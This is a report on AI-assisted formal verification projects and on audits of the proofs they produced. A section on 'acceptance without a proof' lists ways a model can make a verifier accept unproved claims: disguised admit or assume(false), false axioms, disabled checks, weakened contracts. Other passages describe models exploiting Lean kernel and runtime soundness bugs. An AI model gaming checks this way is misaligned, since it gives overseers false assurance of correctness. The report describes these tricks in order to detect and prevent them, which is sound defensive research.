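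New features have no old program to compare with. Theorem Labs argues that much of the work on a growing codebase is transforming existing features, so the specification for a new feature often follows easily from an old one. This is true of part of the work. If a company adds a second currency to its invoicing program, a proof can show that invoices in the original currency stay the same, but not how the program should round amounts in the new currency or which day's exchange rate it should use.

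## Field reports from large verification projects

In most experiments so far, researchers chose programs because they suited the test. During 2026, several teams instead had models prove properties of software that people already use. None of these projects was a controlled experiment, but some of their results don't need a control group. A checked proof establishes its theorem, and a reproducible bug is real, regardless of how the team found them. A control group matters for claims about the method, such as the claim that proof found bugs a careful review would have missed.

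### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest project is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, which they published in October 2026. It began with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that passes the generated bytes to the library. For an imaginary parser it might look like this:

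```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  Document *d = parse(data, size);
  if (d != NULL) free_document(d);
  return 0;
}
```

The function ignores the return value of `parse`, so the test needs no expected answers and fails only if something crashes or trips a built-in check. This makes it easy to turn the test, which covers only the inputs tried, into a theorem that no input under 64 MB causes a crash. Fuzzing could never cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

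According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automated this conversion. Claude then proved the theorems in Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The property is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

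That would settle several questions on a typical review checklist, such as whether the code can read outside an array or follow a null pointer, but only for code that the entry point reaches. Like any no-crash proof, it doesn't show that the code's outputs are correct.

The theorems are about single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when a program starts) and faulty hardware among the risks outside the model. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, dynamically linked to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Many mistakes in the C source would show up in any build, so the proofs are still informative about x86 and ARM builds, but they don't cover compiler bugs on x86 or code that a library includes only for x86.

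### The size of the proofs

The accepted proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. For cJSON, a small library that reads JSON, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C, compared with 27 for seL4, whose proof established far more than the absence of crashes.

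Part of the difference comes from working on the executable, which contains the C library and start-up code as well as cJSON. Each line of C becomes several instructions. The seL4 team also wrote its proof by hand and had to maintain it, so it had a strong reason to keep the proof short.

Keles says Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. If that figure and the 180 million lines of accepted proofs are both right, more than four fifths of what Claude wrote was left out of the accepted proofs. The failed attempts cost money, though they don't weaken the result. Each new release of a library also means a new executable, and a proof about the old executable doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

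### Hundreds of bugs, and no comparison

Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. OpenNET mentions logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries, so the project has a built-in comparison with fuzzing. It has no comparison with a model that simply reads the code, which is a serious omission because models have become very good at finding bugs this way. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning important open-source projects, though people had checked only about 6,000 of them. An ordinary scan of the same libraries might have found some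 of the bugs that Claude found through proof, but nobody can tell how many without running one.

Anthropic's later study, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), suggests that the formal part of verification may not be what finds the bugs. It compares four ways of using models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. The simplest methods worked best. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) identifies these as code review by an agent and informal proof, in which the model argues that the program is correct and treats every gap in the argument as a possible bug.

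In one case, Claude tried to prove that Rust's safety rules work as intended. It found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. The compiler had accepted such programs for more than seven years. Confirming the bug didn't require a proof checker, because anyone can compile the program and see the result. Logic bugs differ from the memory errors in the fuzzing project, so the ranking of methods may not apply to them. Even so, a team that only wants to find bugs may not need formal proofs, but a review cannot show that no crashes remain.

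### Proofs about correct results

The collaboration also tried to prove stronger theorems, including one that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows RFC 1950, the format's published standard. The standard is in English, so the proof depends on a formal version of it, which a reviewer would have to compare with the English text.

In another project, the team used Claude to generate a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it behaves like CPython, the standard Python interpreter. CPython has no complete formal definition, so the proof could only use a formal account of what CPython does. To check that the two interpreters match, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time. OpenNET reports that the remaining programs, roughly 850, were known edge cases.

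Random tests, however, missed five of the seven bugs the researchers planted. Proof has its clearest advantage over testing here, because a sound checker can't accept a proof for a program with a bug that breaks the theorem, however rarely the bug shows up. Seven bugs are too few to show how large the advantage is, since the result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent. The test also doesn't show whether a reviewer would have spotted the five missed bugs.

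### CPython: valid proofs that said too little

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes work on CPython using Claude Opus 5.5. An agent translates each function into Lean line by line and compares the translation's behavior with real Python's on at least 50,000 difficult inputs. The agent then proves properties of the translation, and a second agent looks for faults in the result.

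One function counts the numbers in a Python range. For a range that counts up from `lo` towards `hi`, it returns 1 + (`hi` − 1 − `lo`)/`step`, rounding the division down. Counting from 0 towards 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy keeps C's fixed-size arithmetic, in which large numbers wrap around, because a copy with ordinary whole numbers could hide an overflow.

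At first, Andrews and Zhang asked agents for at least one proof about every function. The agents wrote proofs that Lean accepted, but more than half of the functions in a later review failed. In one file, only 21 percent passed. A typical weak theorem stated that if the range function returns a number, the number is at least zero. This also holds for a version that always crashes, one that returns 0 for very large ranges, and one that is off by one when counting down. The theorem that the function always returns the right count rules out all three.

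The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could pass the same proof. In the file that implements Python's types, it accepted none of 142 functions in the first round and 135 by the fifth. The number of accepted functions sometimes fell, as in the file for enumerations, where it dropped from 34 to 29 in one round. If a review shows that an accepted proof misdescribes Python, the project withdraws the proof and any results that depend on it.

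Lean can accept a proof of a statement that is false for the real Python code if the Lean copy of that code contains a mistake. The copy of Python's JSON encoder, for example, left out the possibility that a request for memory could fail. Andrews and Zhang therefore also test every accepted statement against real Python.

By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython, had passed, with 613,318 lines of Lean. The work had also produced 418 bug reports. Most concern small problems, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Here too, there was no separate search without proofs for comparison, and the four steps include so much testing and close reading that the bug reports can't all be attributed to the proofs. The count of accepted functions also depends on a model's judgement, and a model that reviews another model's work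 may miss the same errors.

### Signal: a deeper claim about one program

Google DeepMind's project on Signal has much stronger theorems than the fuzzing project, but they cover much less code. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove security properties of the machine code of libsignal, the messaging app's core library. One is forward secrecy, which means that past messages stay secret if a key leaks later. Another is post-compromise security, which means that protection is restored after an attacker has temporarily controlled a device.

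VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that researchers and several models wrote the specifications, and people reviewed every one. Gemini agents then wrote the proofs and flagged about 1 percent of the 6.5 million lines for people to look at, which would still be about 65,000 lines. The project took four weeks, though it drew on earlier proofs about Signal produced without AI.

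The proofs exposed no new flaws in the code they covered. To check whether the method would detect a flaw, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed proof, which might only mean that the agents got stuck. It also tests the specifications, because the altered code would have satisfied a specification too weak to exclude the bug. But the team already knew about both bugs, so the test is weak evidence that the specifications would exclude unfamiliar ones.

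The theorems apply to a small test program built around libsignal. The program covers one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use, and it assumes that the underlying cryptographic methods are secure.

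The project's publications give different sizes for the proof. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report more than three million lines, about half the figure in the technical paper published the same day. The difference doesn't affect whether the theorems hold, but it is a reason not to measure achievement by line count.

### Moving to ordinary processors

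Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 set out to close one of the gaps in the RISC-V proofs by working on x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. They started in mid-September 2026, and Leip published the first result six weeks later. It covers one program's run from the moment Linux loads it until it exits, including its memory use, input and output.

Much of the difficulty lies in code the programmer never sees. Before it reaches its own first line, a plain C program that uses glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one that uses musl, a simpler C library, on RISC-V. One routine that runs during start-up, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions and four jumps in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selects for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its developers optimised it for speed.

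The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, but limits what the program may output in that case. This matters little for a desktop tool, but for a device that has to restart safely after a power failure, a reviewer would still need other evidence that start-up works.

The programs must also be single-threaded and statically linked, with their libraries inside the executable. Zellic's work therefore removes the objection about processors and glibc, but not the one about dynamic linking.

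### Proving a model and testing the real code

Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, predates these projects and is a compromise that requires less work. Its developers wrote a simple model of the language, proved properties of the model in Lean, and wrote the production version separately in Rust. They then ran both on large numbers of generated inputs and investigated any disagreement. The developers report finding four bugs while writing proofs and 21 more through testing.

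Cedar's developers needed the tests to find bugs that existed only in the Rust code, because a proof about the model could not have exposed them. The seven planted bugs show that random tests can still miss a difference between model and program. Category Labs also began with proofs about a model, which covered one part of its blockchain software. Its developers later proved the real C++ function equivalent to the model, as category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes.

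Such models can be useful even if nobody links them to the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported asking Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, some for bugs in how parallel tasks interact. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, discuss his report and accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not show whether the code is correct, because Claude's formal version may leave out something important.

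### Human effort and cost

| Project | What the proof covers | Work involved | What stayed unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem, libraries | No crash from 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million lines of Rocq, from specifications generated out of existing tests | Correct output, threads, dynamic linking, other processors |
| Andrews and Zhang | Varied properties of Lean copies of 4,071 functions | 613,318 lines, with up to nine rounds of review per file | That the copies match CPython; most of CPython |
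| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Ten security theorems about one ARM program | Four weeks; people reviewed every specification | Groups, apps, timing leaks, key generation |
| Leip | Full runs of one x86 program | Six weeks, with experts guiding models | Start-up without crashes, threads, dynamic linking |
| CertiRocq | One stage of a compiler | About 96 hours, with an expert explaining the argument | The rest of the compiler |
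| Cedar | Properties of a model | People wrote the model and proofs | That the Rust code matches the model |

The 96-hour compiler proof described earlier comes from CertiRocq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. The project offers the most direct comparison with human labour, but the comparison is based on one person's experience of two proofs, and Claude relied on that person's explanations. Mike Dodds of Galois, another verification company, similarly concluded in 2025 that Claude could complete many hard proof steps in Lean but still needed a human guide.

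The need for guidance seems to depend on the theorem as much as on the model. The no-crash theorems all have the same form, so people could settle that form once and apply it to 239 entry points. For Signal, people had to decide what security means for each part of the protocol. Leip similarly distinguishes work that a team does once, such as checking the processor model, from the smaller task of reviewing the statements about each new program. On this view, the second program should take much less work than the first, but only if its theorem can reuse the same definitions.

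Computing costs are harder to spread in this way, because every new program needs its own proof. Google describes its method as computationally demanding. Chaudhuri, quoted by VPNLab.io, sees "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. The four-week timetable for Signal reflects Google's computing power as well as the model's ability, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary company could afford.

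## Audits of accepted proofs and faults found in verified software

In one review in the CPython project, more than half of the functions reviewed failed, even though Lean had accepted their proofs. Few projects examine accepted proofs this closely, but several audits elsewhere have done so and found faults in specifications, in the code around the verified part, and in the tools that check proofs.

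### Three questions about an accepted program

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that a single acceptance rate conflates: whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification matches what the user asked for.

The answers can differ even for a method that should return the largest number in a list:

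```
// No postcondition
predicate IsMax(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
}
method MaxA(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
{ r := 0; }

// A postcondition that accepts any non-negative number
predicate WeakMax(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }
method MaxB(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures WeakMax(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts both methods, and both return 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. `IsMax` is a good specification, but `MaxA` has no postcondition that uses it. The postcondition of `MaxB` is too weak to rule out the wrong answer.

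Vempaty and colleagues wrote a syntactic test that a method passes if at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function defined in the specification. The test reads the program's text without running the solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds. `MaxA` fails this test and `MaxB` passes.

They applied the test to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula described in 2025, which uses Dafny as an intermediate language. A model writes a Dafny program, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every problem in three sets of Python exercises:

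| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition (share of accepted) | Passed the syntactic test (share of accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The likely reason is the example in the prompt, which comes from the original pipeline. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program whose `expect` statements compare results with the right answers. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs, but assumes during verification that it holds. Acceptance therefore meant that Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. At least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs, or 22 percent, failed HumanEval+,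 a stricter set of tests for the same problems.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that 1.9 percent is not the share of meaningful proofs. For a method that doubles a number, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` is complete but fails the test because it names no predicate, while a named predicate that is true of everything would pass. The 94.7 percent is firmer evidence, because a method without a postcondition gives Dafny no claim about the result to prove. But the experiment used one model and copied one style of prompt, so it can't show how often other tools leave out specifications.

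Accepted HumanEval programs with a postcondition passed the ordinary tests 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for those without one. The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so mainly on harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that writing specifications makes code worse.

### When the proof does refer to the specification

The same team's own pipeline, VCG, also uses Dafny. It has seven agents, including separate ones for writing specifications, writing code and repairing proofs. An early internal audit found that about 27 percent of the components Dafny had accepted failed the syntactic test, though the team says it would need the original records to confirm this figure. VCG now runs the test inside its repair loop, and all 18,008 verified components it produced for the study passed.

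Some Rust programs failed hidden tests even though every component had a proof. On the MBPP-Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed (11.5 percent). On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 percent).

Specifications that don't match the request could explain these failures, but so could the compiler from Dafny to Rust, the way components fit together, a time limit or a mistake in the tests. Vempaty and colleagues don't rank these possible causes. Time limits are a serious possibility, because when Breen and colleagues ran verified programs on contest tests, every failure came from a time or memory limit. The 11 to 15 percent therefore measures how often a structurally sound proof came with a program that failed, and is only an upper estimate of how often a bad specification caused such a failure.

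### Acceptance without a proof

A weak specification still leaves the verifier something to prove. Verifiers also have commands that make them accept a statement with no proof, which people use for unfinished work or for code the verifier can't handle. A model working towards acceptance can use the same commands:

| Method | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | `assume(false)` in Verus, `sorry` in Lean | The current goal needs no proof |
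| Axiom | `axiom fn any_fact() ensures false` in Verus | A false lemma becomes available everywhere |
| Disabled check | `{:verify false}` in Dafny, `external_body` in Verus | The verifier trusts the contract and skips the body |
| Changed contract | An added `requires false` | The proof covers no inputs |

Searching a file for commands such as `admit` and `assume(false)` can miss disguised uses of them. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives examples that import `admit` under the name `shh`, or build `assume(false)` inside a macro. In Lean, a model can also change what a specification means without editing it. Ye and colleagues describe how an agent could declare its own ordering for floating-point numbers, with a priority high enough that Lean uses it everywhere, including in existing specifications. An agent can also prove its theorem about one version of a function and attach different code that runs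 instead.

Ma and colleagues detect changed contracts by comparing the complete specification, including the types it mentions, before and after the model's edits. They let the model add assertions inside a method but reject any new precondition, because it reduces the inputs that the proof covers. Checking only that the original clauses remain would miss an added `requires false`.

There are few measurements of how often models try these shortcuts. When Ma and colleagues penalised these shortcuts in training, failed audits fell to near zero on DafnyBench tasks and to 0.4 percent of submissions on another benchmark, SWE-Proof. These rates include only the shortcuts that the audit recognises. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write specifications, with a similar penalty for empty contracts such as `ensures true`. Without the penalty, an empty contract that verifies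 could receive a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails.

For proof assistants, *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a stricter routine. A script confirms that the statement and imports are unchanged, rejects new axioms and unfinished proofs, and recompiles the file in a clean directory. It then has the proof assistant list everything the theorem assumes and compares the list with the standard axioms. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) instead compares the syntax trees of the problem and the submitted proof. Its developers sorted one prover's cheating tricks into nine patterns.

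A model's proof can also pass because of a bug in the tool. In Lean 4.9.0, the search command `apply?`, combined with a particular type error, could make Lean drop a theorem without a warning before it reached the kernel, so the kernel itself made no mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reproduces proofs of competition problems by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model, that triggered this bug. Listing such a theorem's assumptions in Lean would expose the problem, since the theorem doesn't exist in the compiled file.

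### Checking whether a specification is strong enough

These defences protect a specification that someone has already settled. When a model also writes the specification, that needs testing too. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe for this while preparing VeriContest. It translates a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that checks whether the postcondition allows a given output for a given input. A good postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

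The method needs wrong outputs that look plausible. For each problem, Xie and colleagues had a model write five subtly flawed solutions and used a standard tool to make small changes to the correct code. When they needed more wrong outputs, they altered correct answers directly. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs. In one problem, the program has to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number is absent. The specification didn't rule out results below −1, so it accepted [−9, −8].

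Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions in a benchmark whose specifications experts had already reviewed by hand. It could test only the 85 percent of postconditions that it can translate, and about 7 percent of those were incomplete. This rate is a useful estimate of what careful human review misses in short specifications, though it leaves out any weakness that the chosen wrong outputs didn't reveal.

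Vempaty and colleagues ran the same check on VCG's VeriContest programs. Of the 1,316 that had a full proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7 percent) also passed the checks on their specifications. Some of the others may have failed for technical reasons, since Post2Exe can't translate every postcondition. Even so, the result suggests that correct code often comes with a specification that would also accept incorrect code or that covers the wrong inputs, faults that hidden tests of the code can't detect.

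Dafny can do a similar check without running anything. When one method calls another, Dafny reasons only from the contract of the method it calls, and ignores the body. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses this to turn test cases into tests of the contract:

```
var m := MaxB([5, 3, 7]);
assert m == 7;
```

Dafny rejects the assertion because it can only prove that `m` isn't negative. It would reject the assertion even if the body of `MaxB` were correct.

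*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a proof that covers all inputs, whereas test cases cover only some. The proof shows that any two outputs the specification allows for the same input are equal. It fails for `WeakMax`, which allows both 0 and 1 for any list. An earlier tool could prove that a specification was strong in this sense but not that one was weak, and *DafnyCert* aims to give checkable results in both cases. But a specification that always requires the answer 0 would also count as strong, and a good specification, such as the one for seL4's scheduler, may allow several outputs on purpose.

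If a trusted reference specification exists, a tool can compare the model's specification with it. *VerusEval* (2026) uses Verus to prove that the model's specification is at least as strong as the reference, and at least as weak. It also checks for trivial specifications and tests the model's specification on known inputs and outputs.

Weak specifications are an old problem. *DafnyCert* recounts an earlier study of verified distributed systems, in which researchers made a small change that disabled request deduplication. Deduplication stops a server from carrying out the same request twice when a client resends it. The altered system still passed verification because the specification didn't require deduplication. Rechecking the proof would not have found this fault in the specification.

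Models make such gaps more likely because they write many more specifications and people read fewer of them. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5 percent of the time. They also cite tests in which leading models described existing systems in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. The descriptions scored close to 100 percent on syntax and about 46 percent on agreement with the real code. In a study of Verus specifications, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

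### SP1: 62 instructions announced, 51 proved

SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine from Succinct that runs a RISC-V program and produces a cryptographic proof that the run was correct. The proof relies on a circuit, a set of equations that the numbers recorded for each step must satisfy. If the equations are wrong, the proof doesn't show that the run was correct, so Succinct and the security company Nethermind used Lean to compare the circuit with the official model of RISC-V. In October 2025, they announced that they had verified 62 instructions.

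Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted 51 with complete and correct proofs:

| Group | Announced | Proved | What was wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem was vacuous |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | Two instructions had no theorem; one theorem excluded valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them for the wrong specification; one instruction had no theorem |

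The vacuous theorem was about SLTI, an instruction that compares two numbers. Because of a copying mistake, the theorem assumed that the same entry in the circuit's table was both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy that assumption, so Lean accepted the theorem although it applied to nothing. The circuit was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone fixed the mistake. Until then, a change could have broken the instruction without making any proof fail.

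The faulty memory theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte. Their proofs were also unfinished, but completing them would only have made the error harder to notice.

The theorem that excluded valid inputs concealed a real bug. JALR is a jump instruction that adds two numbers to get an address, then sets the lowest bit of the result to zero. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 left out the last step and required the sum to be divisible by four, so it couldn't produce a cryptographic proof for a valid program that made this jump. The Lean theorem also assumed the sum was divisible by four, so it didn't cover this case. Gunton classes the bug as a possible denial of service, because SP1 would not have accepted a false result. Compilers rarely produce such jumps. Succinct corrected the circuit after the bug was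 reported.

RISC-V's standard test suite revealed the JALR bug. The researcher Alex Hicks then used a language model to look for similar problems. The model listed every theorem with its conclusion and assumptions, and assessed whether each theorem was reasonable for RISC-V. This resembled a checklist review of the theorems rather than the code, and it found the contradictory assumptions and the wrong load sizes. Lean could not have reported either as an error, because both are allowed in a theorem.

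Succinct had disclosed several limits in its announcement, including that the proofs didn't cover memory consistency or the links between parts of the circuit. Gunton credits the company for this, but recommends an independent review before anyone publishes such a claim. The Lean files also didn't record which version of SP1 they described, which made it harder to know what the theorems applied to.

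### Code beside and beneath the proof

Faults can also occur in parts of a program that no theorem covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing an input under a gigabyte returns the original.

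The attacker was a Claude agent, working on a copy without the theorems or documentation so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two problems elsewhere.

One fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. When a 156-byte file falsely listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed.

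The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved too little memory and the program wrote past the end of it. Because the runtime is part of the trusted base, the bug could affect any Lean program that used such arrays, however good its own proofs were.

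The lean-zip article cites a 2011 study in which researchers tested C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random programs. They found bugs in the front end of the C compiler CompCert, which had no proof at the time, but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### Bugs in the proof checker

The bugs that AI tools helped find in Lean's kernel in 2026 are potentially worse, because a fault in the proof checker could make any statement provable.

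Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean in July 2026 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes for 22 July (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

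A few days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it and reported no unusual axioms. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain nested data types, and Kumar's file used this gap to derive a contradiction. This time comparator did not protect against the bug, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for 28 July. Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1 in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*.

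The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Brossard took this as evidence that independent rechecking had not been sufficient. According to de Moura, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but an older version had an unrelated one. The disproof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developer had fixed the unrelated bug a week before the kernel bug became known. In de Moura's view, independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date.

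Using two checkers protects well against accidental errors, but less well against a model that can search for bugs in both and combine them in one proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura expects more such cases because, as Brossard quotes him, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

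In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more bugs that could let a false proof through, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel. With one of them, the result of checking whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier checks. Nanoda rejected the known exploits of that bug but accepted a false proof that exploited the other kernel bug. The third bug was in the runtime, where a counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. It didn't affect checkers built without Lean's runtime.

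These bugs all require specially constructed input, so people who write ordinary Lean code are very unlikely to trigger them by accident. A model rewarded for getting its proofs accepted is a less trustworthy source of proofs. Brossard notes that any certification evidence that relied on the July kernel would need rechecking with a patched one. Software can do that rechecking, whereas a company that finds a flaw in its review procedure has to ask people to read the code again.

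Lean's compiler is another possible source of false proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, Lean's definition returned an empty piece, but the compiled code returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, which allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that trusts compiled code. Lean lists this trust as an extra axiom when someone asks what the theorem depends on.

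### Where the faults were

| Layer | Case | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or weak specification | Programs from the Dafny pipeline; the server without deduplication | Syntactic test; a planted bug |
| Wrong or contradictory theorem | SP1's SLTI and load instructions | A model reading the theorems |
| Inputs that the theorem excludes | SP1's JALR instruction | Standard tests |
| Formal model of the system | Model-written TLA+ descriptions | Comparison with the real code |
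| Code without a proof | lean-zip's archive reader; CompCert's front end | Fuzzing; random programs |
| Front end of the proof tool | DeepSeek-Prover's missing theorems | Audit of benchmark results |
| Compiler and runtime | The short "proof" of Fermat; lean-zip's memory error; the overflowing counter | Code review with a model; fuzzing; adversarial testing |
| Proof checker's kernel | Two bugs in July and two in September | People working with models |
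| Not established | VCG programs that failed hidden tests | Hidden tests |

Keles cites such faults to argue that a bug report deserves more confidence than a claim of verification. A person can check a bug report because it describes one input and one wrong result, whereas a claim of verification covers every input, and one mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can invalidate it. Keles considers this trusted base huge even for proofs about executables. seL4 and CompCert both had bugs despite years of expert review.

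The argument for proofs is that they leave fewer faults and make the remaining ones easier to locate. In lean-zip and CompCert, testing found bugs only outside the verified parts. This supports the claim that proofs leave fewer faults, though the lean-zip experiment didn't fuzz an ordinary compression library for comparison. SP1 supports the claim that faults are easier to locate. Lean required the authors to write down every assumption, so Gunton could list them all, and the JALR bug lay behind one that a comment in the file already marked as unproved.

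Both advantages depend on having a meaningful theorem. A reviewer can find an unjustified assumption in a theorem's text, but if a method like `MaxA` has no postcondition, the reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

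## Studies of checklist review and direct comparisons with proof

The audits found faults that accepted proofs had missed, but reviews miss faults too. To measure how many, researchers plant known defects in a program and ask people to review it. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) uses three common measures: the share of planted defects that reviewers find, the time they take, and the number of false positives (reported defects that are not real). All three matter, because a reviewer who reported every line as defective would find every planted defect.

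### Reviewers with and without a checklist

In *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues set out a plan for testing whether guidance helps reviewers. Professional developers each did three reviews. Some worked ad hoc, with no instructions on how to read the code, some had a checklist, and some had a guided checklist that also gave them a strategy for working through the code. The researchers expected guidance to lower cognitive load (the mental effort of reviewing) and so help reviewers find more defects.

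Wurzel Gonçalves (2022) reports no strong relationship between the guidance reviewers had, such as a checklist, and how well they reviewed. The checklist may have lowered cognitive load, but reviewers under a higher load did better, possibly because participants were generally ineffective and slow. Those who found the task hardest may have been the ones who engaged with the code.

The best kind of checklist seemed to depend on the task. Wurzel Gonçalves explains in *Checklists make for better software*, a Horizons magazine article about the study, that a simple checklist worked better than the guided one for complex changes because the guided one restricted how reviewers approached the code. The article's title overstates what the experiment showed. The participants had little experience of code review, as Horizons notes, so the result may not apply to a safety team that reviews code regularly.

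A checklist might also distract reviewers from faults that aren't on it. *First Come First Served* (2022) cites an experiment that tested a similar worry by showing reviewers a comment about one bug before they began. The experimenters expected the reviewers to look for more bugs of that type and overlook others, but they didn't. But a single comment is a much weaker influence than a long checklist.

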